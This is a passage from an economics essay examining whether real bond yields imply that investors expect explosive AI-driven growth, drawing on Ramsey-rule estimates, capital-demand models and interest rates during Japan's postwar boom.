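Utility can have a limit without the slope rising as people get richer, because any constant slope above 1 already implies one. With γ equal to 2, an extra dollar loses value so quickly that even infinite consumption adds a finite amount of utility. When Jones chooses his numbers to match the value of a year of life, Americans already have six sevenths of the maximum utility.

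Jones uses this to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. With γ equal to 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ equal to 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent and carries a 4 percent risk.

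The same model gives a reason to doubt that the regressions' slope of 0.5 describes how people value consumption. With γ equal to 0.5 and the same value of life today, the model implies that society should never stop the AI, even though extinction would eventually be almost certain, because the rare futures in which humanity survived would be rich enough to outweigh all the others. Few people would accept that gamble, so their marginal utility probably falls faster than a slope of 0.5 implies. If so, something else, such as new goods, must weaken the response of interest rates to growth.

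The slope does rise with consumption if people approach satiation faster than Jones's formula allows. If each extra $1,000 of annual consumption cuts marginal utility by the same percentage, the slope is proportional to consumption. A slope of 0.5 today would become 1 when people are twice as rich and 5 when they are ten times as rich. With 2 percent growth and impatience of 1 percent, the ten-year yield would be 2.1 percent, compared with 2.0 percent if the slope stayed at 0.5. With 30 percent growth, the yield would be about 65 percent instead of 14. The limiting case is the post-scarcity economy that Andrews and Farboodi discuss.

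Steepening of this kind matters most when the boom is nearly certain, because otherwise the yield ceiling limits its effect.

### What people's behaviour implies about the slope

Economists can also estimate the slope from how strongly people shift consumption between now and later when interest rates change. The strength of that response is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), and the slope is its reciprocal. Robert Hall argued in an influential 1988 paper that the EIS is close to zero, which implies a very steep slope.

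*Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) collects 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) from 169 studies and finds that researchers too often discard negative and statistically insignificant results. A negative EIS makes little economic sense, but if the true value is near zero, chance alone should produce many negative estimates, and discarding them makes the average too high. Havranek estimates that this selective reporting raises the average by about 0.5. After correcting for it, he finds a mean of zero in studies of whole economies. In his working paper, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2013), he reports a corrected mean of 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own financial assets. He also judges values above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence, whereas Chow and colleagues assume a value of 1.

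*Estimating the elasticity of intertemporal substitution using mortgage notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) avoids some of the problems of economy-wide data. In Britain, the mortgage rate jumps when a loan exceeds certain fractions of the home's value. Many people borrow just below these thresholds to get the lower rate, which means giving up some consumption now. The paper estimates how willing people are to shift consumption over time from how many do this and how much less they borrow. The estimated EIS is only about 0.1, which implies a slope near 10.

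The next table applies the Ramsey rule to these estimates, with impatience at 1 percent. For comparison, it includes the lowest regression slope from the 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues.

| Basis for the slope | Slope | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest regression estimate | 0.19 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Assumption of Chow and colleagues | 1 | 3% | 31% |
| Asset holders, EIS of 0.4 | 2.5 | 6% | 76% |
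| Asset holders, EIS of 0.3 | 3.3 | 8% | 101% |
| British mortgage borrowers, EIS of 0.1 | 10 | 21% | 301% |

The defenders can't use the behavioural estimates to dismiss concerns about a small slope, because the estimates imply interest rates that are far too high when applied directly to bond yields. A slope of 10 would put the real rate at 21 percent with ordinary growth, while the US thirty-year real yield was 2.75 percent in March 2026. Even the estimates for asset holders give rates two or three times too high.

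Much of the gap between the two kinds of estimate may come from the weak correlation itself. Regressing interest rates on growth gives the slope directly, while regressing consumption growth on interest rates gives the EIS, which is the inverse of the slope. If the two variables hardly move together, both coefficients will be small, so the first regression suggests a slope near zero and the second a slope near infinity, even from the same data. In the data that Chow and colleagues use, for example, regressing inflation-linked yields on GDP forecasts gives a slope of 0.60 and an R² of 0.21. The reverse regression would give a coefficient of 0.21/0.60, or 0.35, which would imply a slope of 2.9 if read as an EIS. Havranek's corrected mean of zero for whole economies is therefore better evidence of a weak correlation than of an infinite slope.

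This cannot explain the mortgage result, which does not rely on economy-wide movements. Mortgage borrowers may be the wrong people to study, since they have large debts and fixed commitments, while wealthier investors have more influence on bond prices. New goods could also explain part of the difference. A borrower choosing between two mortgages will face the same future products either way, so her choice depends on γ alone, whereas a comparison of interest rates with growth over time also includes the effect of new products. In Trammell's model, γ could be 2.5 while the real rate stayed at 2 percent if the product range grew by 1.6 percent a year and consumption by 2 percent.

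In that case, the outcome at 30 percent growth would depend even more on the pace of invention. The real rate would be 16 percent if new products kept their historical share of growth, but 72 percent if they continued to grow by 1.6 percent a year. Trammell makes a related point in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). People can save heavily even when extra consumption quickly loses its value within any one year, because they expect better things to buy later.

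### When the model's interest rates miss the real ones

Matthew Canzoneri, Robert Cumby and Behzad Diba tested the link between consumption and interest rates more directly in 2007. They calculated the rates that US consumption data imply under several utility functions, including some with habits, and compared them with the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve targets. The implied and actual rates were mostly negatively correlated, and the gap between them varied systematically with monetary policy.

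This damages the behavioural estimates most. Turning an EIS of 0.1 into a slope of 10 assumes that market interest rates follow the same equation as an individual's saving decision. If they do not, an EIS of 0.1 can be accurate for mortgage borrowers even though a slope of 10 is useless for predicting bond yields. A regression of yields on growth forecasts can describe ordinary times without that assumption, but extending the line to 30 percent growth requires some theory, and the obvious candidate is the equation that failed this test.

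The failure is less serious for long-term bonds, because the Federal Reserve has less control over their yields than over the overnight rate. But the model also mispredicts long-term yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call its overprediction "a known issue in the literature" and suggest that adding precautionary saving would lower the predicted rate.

That works much better for a slope of 1 than for a slope of 10. With a slope of 10, precautionary saving could bring the predicted 21 percent down to 2.75 only if annual consumption growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Some households face that much risk, but total consumption in rich countries is normally much steadier. With a slope of 1, the model is off by only a percentage point or so, and many factors could explain the difference. If those factors lower the real rate by the same amount at every growth rate, the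 predicted rise during an AI boom is unaffected. If their effect increases with growth, the rise will be smaller, and nobody can distinguish the two cases with data from economies that grow by 2 percent a year.

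## Would demand for capital raise bond yields whatever savers prefer?

The Ramsey rule explains interest rates by what savers want, but borrowers affect rates too. Suppose AI lets a company spend $100 million on a data centre and earn $30 million a year from it after all costs. The company gains by borrowing at any rate below 30 percent. If many companies have such opportunities, they will compete for loans and push interest rates up. Savers could then earn more by lending to companies than by holding a government bond that yields 3 percent, so the bond's price must fall until its yield can compete. This argument does not depend on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, so it seems to hold even if the slope is small or uncertain.

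### The return on capital

The return on capital is what one more dollar of machines, buildings or software adds to output in a year, minus depreciation. Better technology raises this return. A larger stock of capital lowers it, because firms make their most profitable investments first. Maresca's 2025 model uses the standard formula

return on capital = α(AL/K)^(1 − α) − δ

where A is productivity, L is labour and K is capital. He sets capital's share of income, α, at 0.36 and annual depreciation, δ, at 2.5 percent. If the return starts at 3 percent and productivity doubles overnight, the return jumps to about 6 percent. Firms then invest more, K rises and the return falls. Once the capital stock has doubled too, the return is back at 3 percent.

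The long-run return still depends on savers. In the simplest models, people live forever and will finance any amount of investment at an interest rate of ρ + γg, but none at a lower rate. If long-run growth is unchanged, extra demand for capital therefore gives the economy more machines but the same long-run interest rate. Rates are higher only while firms are still investing to catch up with the new technology.

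AI could make that period very long. The return on capital normally falls because new machines need scarce workers, but an AI system is capital that can do a worker's tasks. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows that firms can then expand machines and AI labour together. The return stays constant until they run out of something else, such as data or electricity.

In an economy like that, technology sets the interest rate, and savers' preferences determine how fast the economy grows. If capital earns 16 percent however much of it there is, and impatience is 1 percent, then under the Ramsey rule consumption grows by (16 − 1)/γ percent a year. That is 15 percent if the slope γ is 1 and 30 percent if it is 0.5.

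### Why returns must exceed growth in the long run

An economy cannot grow at 30 percent forever with an interest rate of 16 percent, however. Take a piece of land whose rent is $1 next year and then keeps pace with output, rising by 30 percent a year. If investors discount future rent at a rate R above 30 percent, the land is worth

value = next year's rent / (R − growth)

The land is worth $10 at a discount rate of 40 percent, $20 at 35 percent and $100 at 31 percent. At exactly 30 percent, every year's rent is worth the same 77 cents today, and since the rent never stops, the total is infinite. At lower rates, later payments are worth more today than earlier ones. Landowners could then borrow as much as they liked against future rent and spend the money now. The economy could not produce enough goods to meet their demand, so interest rates would rise until they exceeded growth.

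This sets a minimum interest rate that does not depend on γ. Permanent growth of 30 percent requires a discount rate above 30 percent, which rules out a slope of 0.5 unless people are extremely impatient.

The floor on interest rates is strict only if the growth is permanent. Suppose growth of 30 percent lasts for thirty years and then drops to 2 percent, and investors discount at 5 percent throughout. The land is then worth about 18,000 times next year's rent, compared with 33 times in an economy that always grows at 2 percent. That price is extraordinary but finite, so a temporary boom does not strictly require high interest rates. But if rates stayed low, the price of land, and of anything else whose income kept pace with output, would rise several hundredfold, which would be hard to overlook.

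Demand for capital can't push bond yields above the ceiling either, because a bond keeps its usual value in the futures where AI never arrives, whatever the cause of high rates after AI arrives.

### Forecasts of higher demand

In a 2024 newspaper column, Cowen argued that AI would raise real interest rates for several decades. He expects heavy spending on chips, data centres and the power plants to run them, then on other projects that AI makes worthwhile. If AI made desalination cheap, for example, developers could build in dry parts of California, Arizona and Nevada. He likens artificial general intelligence to billions of workers joining the world economy at about the same time, and thinks it could raise investment by 5 percent of US GDP or more. Savings would probably not keep up, because ageing societies are spending down their wealth. Eventually AI would create enough new wealth to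 bring rates down again. He calls this forecast "more a guess than a prediction".

Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) argues in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that AI could raise interest rates because firms would want more capital and households would save less. The point about saving restates the Ramsey rule, so only the point about capital is independent of the slope. In 2025, Barr modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate of interest, the real rate consistent with an economy in balance. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, made similar remarks in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). Both are discussing growth that is small by the standards of this debate. Barr cites an estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity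 growth over the next decade.

Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates how much such a boom would raise interest rates. In his model of the advanced economies, people work, retire and die, and they will hold more wealth only if it earns a higher return, so extra demand for capital raises the interest rate permanently. He estimates that the natural rate has fallen by about 5 percentage points since 1970, mainly because people want to hold more wealth, and is now about 0.6 percent, with a plausible range of 0 to 1.2 percent. In his AI scenario, it rises by about one percentage point over several years. A lasting fear of inflation would raise it by the same amount much sooner.

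One percentage point is only about a third of the rise in the US thirty-year real yield between the start of 2022 and March 2026. It would take several of the six forces Rachel considers, which also include rearmament and a retreat from global trade, to return rates to their pre-2008 levels. He also finds that people's supply of capital and firms' demand for it both respond more strongly to the interest rate in his new long-run equilibrium than they did in 1970, so the same extra demand would move the rate less.

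Faster growth on its own could produce opposite results depending on how long it lasts. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models four outcomes. If AI changes little, output keeps growing by 2 percent a year and the natural rate stays the same. If AI gives productivity growth a limited boost, the natural rate rises. It also rises if AI starts to improve itself and growth becomes explosive, in which case labour's share of income falls towards zero.

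The fourth outcome is a "demand bottleneck". Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to the owners of capital, who invest it in more AI. Firms foresee having fewer customers, so they stop automating. Growth rises and then drops below 2 percent, and the natural rate follows the same path, ending below its level before AI. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how quickly competition reduces AI firms' profits and how soon their products become obsolete, and nobody can measure either today. Growth is low by the time rates are, so the bottleneck does not show that enormous growth can coexist with low rates. However, a thirty-year yield could stay fairly low while the economy boomed if investors expected the boom to end early.

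Some of the extra demand for capital has already arrived. According to the BIS, the five largest operators of data centres plan to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, more than their earnings can cover. Fortune (2026) reports that American companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds between January and July 2026, 27 percent more than a year earlier. So much new debt would normally raise the premium that companies pay over Treasury yields. The market analyst Ed Yardeni observes that the premium on AI companies' bonds has barely moved, and he concludes that Treasury yields have risen instead.

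Companies can also borrow at floating rates and then use swaps to exchange their floating payments for fixed ones, which puts much the same pressure on long-term rates as selling long-term bonds. BNN Bloomberg (2026) gives an estimate that such swaps were equivalent to $50 billion of ten-year bonds in a single quarter. At that pace, a year of swaps would equal more than a third of the ten-year notes that the Treasury sold over the past year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed AI companies' borrowing for one sell-off in the bond market, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

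Bessent has an obvious interest in that explanation, since the alternative is that investors have lost some confidence in the government's finances. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasury bonds, which would also raise yields. Even if Yardeni and Bessent are right, their explanation doesn't help anyone infer growth forecasts from yields, because a handful of companies can push yields up by borrowing heavily even if hardly any investor expects growth of 30 percent.

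### Safe bonds and risky capital

A government bond has to match the return on a data centre only if investors see the two as close substitutes, which they may not, because the data centre could lose money. Suppose a project costs $100 and will pay either $200 or $60 next year, with equal odds. Its average return is 30 percent. But the company can safely promise lenders only $60, so even at an interest rate of zero it can raise no more than $60 in safe debt. The other $40 must come from investors willing to take a risk. If the project paid $130 in either case, the company could finance all of it with safe debt, and would compete with the government for lenders until the safe rate reached 30 percent. The effect of AI investment on the safe rate therefore depends on both how high the return is and how much of it is certain.

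The condition that returns must exceed growth allows for the same gap between the safe rate and the return on risky assets. Income from land and shares is uncertain, so investors discount it at the safe rate plus a risk premium. If growth is 2 percent, the safe rate is 1 percent and the premium is 6 percentage points, the discount rate is 7 percent. Prices are finite because this rate exceeds growth, even though the safe rate does not.

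In his 2019 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Olivier Blanchard said that the US government's borrowing rate had usually been below the country's growth rate. In *Asset Pricing in a Low Rate Environment* (2023), Azinovic, Cole and Kubler note that yields on US government bonds had fallen since 1980 to below the growth rate of nominal output. They reproduce low safe rates and realistic share prices in a model where firms are born and die. Turnover among firms also means that companies that do not yet exist will earn part of any future growth, so shares in today's companies need not keep pace with output. The BIS reports that the gap between yields and nominal growth has since reversed in many countries, with yields now higher.

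If growth were permanently 30 percent and the safe rate stayed at 3 percent, the risk premium would have to exceed 27 points, more than four times an ordinary premium of about 6 points. In Rachel's model, a higher risk premium lowers the safe rate by almost the same amount, so a large enough increase could cancel the effect of faster growth. But it is hard to explain why the premium would rise that much.

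### Workers who can only hold bonds

One explanation comes from Maresca's 2026 model, summarised on Marginal Revolution, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium (the extra return on shares) rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

The result comes from a division between workers and owners of capital. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the paper's description of workers who live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets. When they expect AI to take their jobs, they save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their savings go into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down. The gains from AI go to the owners of capital. Bonds pay a fixed sum, so workers who hold them get none of the growth, but they have no better way to provide for years without wages.

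The Ramsey rule can still hold for these workers if g stands for growth in their own consumption rather than everyone's. With impatience of 1 percent and a slope of 1, a worker who expects her consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year will accept an interest rate of 1 − 1, or zero. Total consumption can grow by 11 percent at the same time because the owners' consumption grows faster than that. Precautionary saving would further lower the rate she accepts.

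The model also satisfies the condition on growth and returns. With a safe rate near zero and a premium above 20 percentage points, shares return more than 20 percent, well above the growth rate of 11 percent.

It is less obvious why the owners of capital would leave the safe rate so low, since they could borrow from workers at almost no interest and buy more capital that returns over 20 percent on average. Their borrowing would raise the safe rate, so if it stays low, they must find the extra risk unattractive or be unable to borrow more. Under a standard portfolio rule, the share of wealth an investor puts into risky assets is proportional to their premium over the safe rate divided by the variance of their returns. If the premium rises from 6 to 20 percentage points, the variance must rise 3.3-fold to keep that share the same. The standard deviation of annual returns would then have to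 rise from, for example, 20 percent to about 37 percent. Returns could be that volatile in an economy that AI is transforming, but if they were much less volatile, the owners would have a strong reason to borrow.

The other vulnerable assumption is that workers cannot buy shares. Many already do, and the BIS notes that American households hold more shares relative to their income and wealth than they did a few decades ago. *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper that AI agents wrote for the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, assumes that ordinary investors can buy listed AI shares but not stakes in private AI companies. They buy the listed shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods, which makes the shares expensive. They therefore accept a low average return, whereas investors in Maresca's model demand an exceptionally high one. Savings that go into shares also push bond yields down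 less.

But few workers own enough shares to replace a lifetime of wages, so the mechanism could still operate in a weaker form. It does not depend on AI either. In *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, Donaldson, Kim and Mehra (2025) use extra precautionary saving to help explain why real interest rates fell in recent decades. In their model, saving rises so much that safe assets seem scarce, although their supply has not changed.

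In Maresca's model, yields fall only slightly at every maturity, so the thirty-year yield would look normal even if investors expected growth to rise more than fivefold, to 11 percent. That is still far below 30 percent, though, and at higher growth rates the premium would have to widen further to hold the safe rate down.

### A race to own capital

A year earlier, Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. In his 2025 model, all households are identical and all of them can own capital. When AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year and AI replaces all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, but it now belongs to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share is proportional to

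(its capital / average capital)^λ

at the moment of arrival. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour, and if λ is 4, it gets 46 percent more.

Labour earns 64 percent of income in the model, so a slightly larger share of it, kept forever, is a valuable prize. Only capital counts towards winning it. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of the prize and wants compensation, so the interest rate is roughly

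return on capital + chance of arrival × value of the AI labour that more capital would win

The table shows the rates in the model's first year, before AI arrives. It uses two forecasts of the arrival date, one based on Cotra's estimates and the other on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
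| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without the race, the prospect of AI hardly affects the one-year rate, since AI will probably not arrive within the year, but with the race the rate more than triples immediately. If rates behaved like this, a real yield below 3 percent would be very strong evidence that investors did not expect AI on either timeline.

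Households in the model initially save about 80 percent of their income, which Maresca himself calls extreme, and real households would respond less dramatically. Because the model's households all save equally, none gets ahead. Their saving also increases the capital stock, which lowers the return on capital in production. So in the model, interest rates rise even as capital becomes less productive, whereas Cowen expects them to rise because capital becomes more productive.

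Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". They predict opposite effects on the interest rate because they differ in which asset people can use to protect themselves against AI. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital and bonds don't help them win AI labour, so people want to sell bonds and the interest rate rises. In the 2026 model, workers can buy only bonds, so the interest rate falls.

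A small change to the 2025 model has a similar effect. If wealth held in bonds counted towards the prize as much as capital did, lenders would no longer need compensation for missing out. The interest rate would then equal the return on capital, and the race would lower both because the extra saving pushes that return down. It is not obvious that a future government or market would treat a millionaire in bonds worse than a millionaire in shares.

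### Wealthy savers and safer government debt

Caballero's model of the AI boom adds a reason for rates to fall even if nobody fears losing a job. His capital owners value wealth for its own sake, so they accept lower returns as they get richer. In the long run the interest rate is

ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for it. If θW rises from 1 to 3, the rate halves. AI shifts income to these owners, so rates rise while firms are investing heavily and end up lower than before, much as Cowen predicts. But the economy has stopped growing by the time the lower rate applies, so the model does not show that rates would stay low during a long period of 30 percent growth. A separate paper that is not about AI, Caballero (2026), in *The Safe-Debt Laffer Curve*, suggests that wealthy investors could also absorb much of the safe debt that governments issue. They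 put much of what the government pays them to hold its debt back into safe assets. In his illustrative calculation, each extra dollar of US debt added 69 cents to the net supply of safe assets in 2015 but only 18 cents in 2026.

AI could also lower Treasury yields by making the US government a safer borrower. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, use this to explain why Treasury yields tend to fall when AI companies release major new models. Taxes ultimately pay for the debt, and faster growth raises tax revenue. By their estimate, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026) quotes, each 1 percent of extra GDP raises tax revenue by 1.07 percent. One extra percentage point of growth would raise the fundamental value of the debt by 108 percent, while one point less would lower it by 87 percent. Because the gain is larger than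 the loss, uncertainty about growth also raises the debt's value. Equal odds of the two changes would raise it by about 10 percent on average.

However, a bondholder cannot collect more than the government has promised her. If the bond promises $100, she gets $100 whether tax revenue is just enough or ten times what the government needs. Faster growth can therefore remove the extra yield that investors demand when they doubt the government's finances, and it may restore some of the premium they once paid for safety. After that, more growth does not make the debt safer. The resulting fall in yields could easily hide the effect of a modest boom, but it could not offset a rise of 14 or 28 points.

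## What happened to interest rates where growth was much faster than usual?

Japan, South Korea and China each grew by 8 to 10 percent a year for long periods after the Second World War. An 8-point rise in growth, from 2 to 10 percent, is sixteen times the largest change in a GDP forecast that Chow and colleagues kept in their main regressions. They did not study these economies, mainly because past real interest rates are hard to measure.

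If impatience is 1 percent and growth is 10 percent, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 3 percent with a slope of 0.2, 6 percent with a slope of 0.5 and 11 percent with a slope of 1. At 2 percent growth, the same slopes give 1.4, 2 and 3 percent, so the slopes should be much easier to tell apart in a boom.

### Interest rates during the East Asian booms

Japan's economy grew by 9.7 percent a year from 1955 to 1965, according to the Ministry of Finance, and by 10.9 percent a year from 1967 to 1971. For most of this time the government capped the interest rates banks could pay depositors and influenced the rates they charged firms, as Yülek describes in *On the Financial Repression in Japan During the High Growth Period (1953-73)*. Deposits paid about 4 percent, and the average bank loan cost between 7 and 8 percent.

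Many firms paid more than the stated rate, because banks made them leave part of each loan on deposit. A firm that borrowed 100 yen at 7.5 percent and left 25 of them in the bank at 4 percent paid a net 6.5 yen for the use of 75, or 8.7 percent. If it had to leave 40 yen, it paid 9.8 percent. (Yülek's own adjusted rates are lower, apparently because they start from the central bank's discount rate instead of the rate on loans.)

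The table gives average rates for 1967–71 in percent. The predictions use actual growth of 10.9 percent.

| | Nominal | Real, by consumer prices | Real, by wholesale prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | 4.0 | −1.7 | 2.5 |
| Bank loan | 7.5 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Loan with 25% left on deposit | 8.7 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Loan with 40% left on deposit | 9.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Predicted with a slope of 0.2 | | 3.2 | 3.2 |
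| Predicted with a slope of 0.5 | | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Predicted with a slope of 1 | | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Estimates of Japan's real interest rates depend heavily on the price index used. From 1953 to 1973, consumer prices rose by 4.4 percent a year and wholesale prices by only 1.3 percent. Ronald McKinnon and Akiyoshi Horiuchi, two economists who thought Japan's real rates were high, used wholesale prices. Yülek replies that consumer prices better represent the choice between spending and saving, which the Ramsey rule describes. Adjusted for consumer prices, loans fit a slope of about 0.2 and deposits lost money every year. But a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory would care more about the prices of manufactured goods, and borrowing was fairly expensive relative to those prices.

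South Korea's government had even more direct control. Park Chung Hee nationalised the banks soon after his 1961 coup, which let him set domestic interest rates outside the informal market, as Amsden notes in *Third World Industrialization*. Official real rates were close to zero or negative. China also held down domestic rates and restricted foreign capital to keep its currency weak and its exports cheap, according to the World Economic Forum's *The problem with secular stagnation* (2015).

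Capital could earn a good return while savers earned very little. In Singapore, the return on capital stayed constant even though the country accumulated capital rapidly. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, finds that financial controls do not explain why this constant return does not match the national accounts. He estimates that Singapore's productivity grew over two percentage points a year faster than the conventional estimate, which would help explain why returns did not fall.

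### Why people saved more when growth was fast

Saving rates in Japan and other East Asian countries rose after growth took off, a pattern that Christopher Carroll and David Weil examined in 1994. Japanese households' surplus (their saving minus their own investment, for example in housing) averaged 7 percent of national output in 1954–56 and 10 percent in 1971–73, in figures Yülek reproduces. The rise is surprising because someone whose income will double in seven years has little reason to save today, and even less if her savings will lose 1.7 percent of their purchasing power every year.

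Interest rate controls cannot explain why households saved so much. The government capped the interest banks paid on deposits, but households still chose how much to deposit. A shortage of consumer credit might explain why they did not borrow against their future incomes, but they could have spent everything they earned, and instead they saved a large part of it.

Some of the link between saving and growth is accounting. In an economy closed to foreign capital, saving has to equal investment, and fast growth requires a lot of investment. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, keeping that ratio constant takes net investment of 6 percent of output at 2 percent growth and 30 percent at 10 percent growth. Japanese depositors supplied much of the saving behind Japan's fast growth at a loss, whereas in the simple theory firms can attract that much saving only by offering high interest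 rates.

One possible reason is that people form spending habits. Carroll, Overland and Weil (1995) show in *Saving and growth with habit formation* that such people can save more when growth speeds up. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 90. If its income grows by 10 percent a year but its spending grows by only 5 percent, after five years it earns 161 and spends 115, and its saving rate has risen from 10 to 29 percent.

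Differences between generations can have the same effect. Suppose workers save 20 percent of their wages, earn no interest on it, and spend it thirty years later, when they are old. If wages grow 2 percent a year, today's workers earn 1.8 times what the old once earned, so they save 20 for every 11 that the old spend, and net saving is 9 percent of wages. If wages grow 10 percent a year, today's workers earn 17 times as much, and the old spend only about 1 for every 20 that workers save. Net saving is then 19 percent of wages, even though no individual has become more willing to save.

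Neither explanation carries over easily to AI. The calculation for generations assumes that workers save the same share of their wages however fast their own pay will grow, but at 30 percent growth a worker's income could increase 14-fold in ten years, which gives her a strong reason to put off saving. The habit effect is clearest when growth is unexpected, since *Saving and Growth* (1995) describes it as consumption responding slowly to unexpected income. But the argument from bond yields is about growth that investors already expect.

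### Capital flows to slower-growing countries

A country that can borrow abroad does not need to save more to invest more. *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (Gourinchas and Jeanne, 2007) used this to test the standard theory on 69 developing countries, using data from 1980 to 2000. In its model, a country with fast productivity growth borrows abroad because its firms have more profitable investments to make and its households want to spend some of their future income now.

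Faster-growing countries tended to receive less capital from abroad. South Korea's output per worker grew by 5.4 percent a year and it invested 32 percent of GDP, but it received almost no net capital from abroad. Madagascar's output per worker shrank by 1.3 percent a year and it invested 2.8 percent of GDP, but its net inflows averaged 6 percent of output. Across the whole sample, fast growth must therefore have raised saving more than investment.

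This is probably the best historical evidence against the bond-market argument. When South Korea saved more than it needed, it could lend the surplus to other countries, but the world as a whole has nobody else to lend to. If an AI boom everywhere made people want to save more than firms wanted to invest, interest rates would have to fall until the two matched.

Whether that would happen depends on why the fast-growing countries saved so much. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2013) connect the pattern to central banks building up reserves of foreign assets. To the extent that reserves are the cause, the saving reflects government policy and is weak evidence of how households respond to the prospect of becoming rich. Schroth (2016) attributes the pattern to the limited supply of consumer credit in developing countries. Americans can borrow much more easily, so this effect should be weaker in a boom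 led by the United States.

A third explanation would still apply in an AI boom. Benhima (2008) adds investment risk to the standard model and finds that fast-growing countries then invest more at home but also buy foreign bonds as a precaution. AI investments are risky too, and if their owners want to hold safe assets alongside them, demand for government bonds could rise during the boom.

(Capital was also less free to move than the test assumes. On an index of financial openness that runs from 0 to 100, South Korea scored 22 for the period before 1989 and about 32 afterwards, while Madagascar went from 15 to 29. Gourinchas and Jeanne argue that such barriers would shrink the flows without reversing their direction, which is reasonable for private capital but less so for reserves.)

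### Do the East Asian interest rates count as evidence?

Defenders of the bond-market argument can object that governments set these interest rates, so the rates are weak evidence of what a free market would have charged. The objection is largely right about deposits. Firms wanted more loans than the banks could fund, so the Bank of Japan lent the banks the difference. Yülek cites an estimate that deposit ceilings accounted for about 70 percent of the subsidies that banks received in 1966–70. The ceilings would have provided no subsidy if banks would have paid depositors 4 percent anyway.

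A few Japanese interest rates were not controlled, including the rate on very short loans between banks and the yield on telephone company bonds. Both were generally higher than the rate on bank loans, so controls held lending rates down. But no rate in Yülek's chart of the period exceeds 15 percent. A slope of 1 would imply a nominal rate of 17.6 percent, given growth of 10.9 percent and inflation of 5.7 percent.

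That comparison assumes savers knew how fast the economy and prices would grow, which they did not. Japan's Ministry of Finance, in *1955-1959*, compares the growth targets in successive government plans with what happened:

| Plan period | Planned growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–60 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 1958–62 | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| 1961–70 | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 1964–68 | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| 1967–71 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
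| 1970–75 | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Japan's planners expected a boom throughout, but a slower one than the country got, and they raised their growth target above 10 percent just before growth collapsed. They also underestimated inflation. The plan for 1967–71 assumed that consumer prices would rise by about 3 percent a year, but they rose by 5.7 percent. If savers and firms shared these forecasts, they expected higher real interest rates and slower growth than they got.

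Both mistakes make the slope look flatter than it was. The next table shows the slope that would explain each interest rate in 1967–71, assuming impatience is 1 percent.

| | Slope from actual growth and inflation | Slope from planned growth and inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bank loan | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Loan with 25% left on deposit | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Loan with 40% left on deposit | 0.29 | 0.71 |

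For ordinary loans, replacing outcomes with plans raises the slope sixfold. Even the free rates cannot settle the matter. A nominal yield of 12.2 percent would imply a slope of 0.5 if people foresaw what happened, and a slope of 1 if they believed the plan. (The plan is only a rough guide to private expectations. Firms that borrowed as heavily as Japan's did may have been more optimistic than the government.)

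Japan's closed capital market is a weaker objection, and arguably an advantage, because Japan had to fund its investment from its own saving, as the whole world would in an AI boom. The thin bond market is a more serious problem. Only firms in basic industries could issue bonds, and regulation kept the prices of new bonds artificially high, so banks could resell them only at a loss. Japan's boom therefore provides no good measure of a long-term safe yield, the rate that the argument about AI relies on.

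So the interest rates are compatible with almost any slope between zero and 1. The evidence from saving is less open to the objections, because households chose how much to save at rates they could see. Japanese depositors still saved when, even on the planners' forecasts, they expected a real return of only 1 percent in an economy growing by 8 percent.

### Smaller accelerations in freer markets

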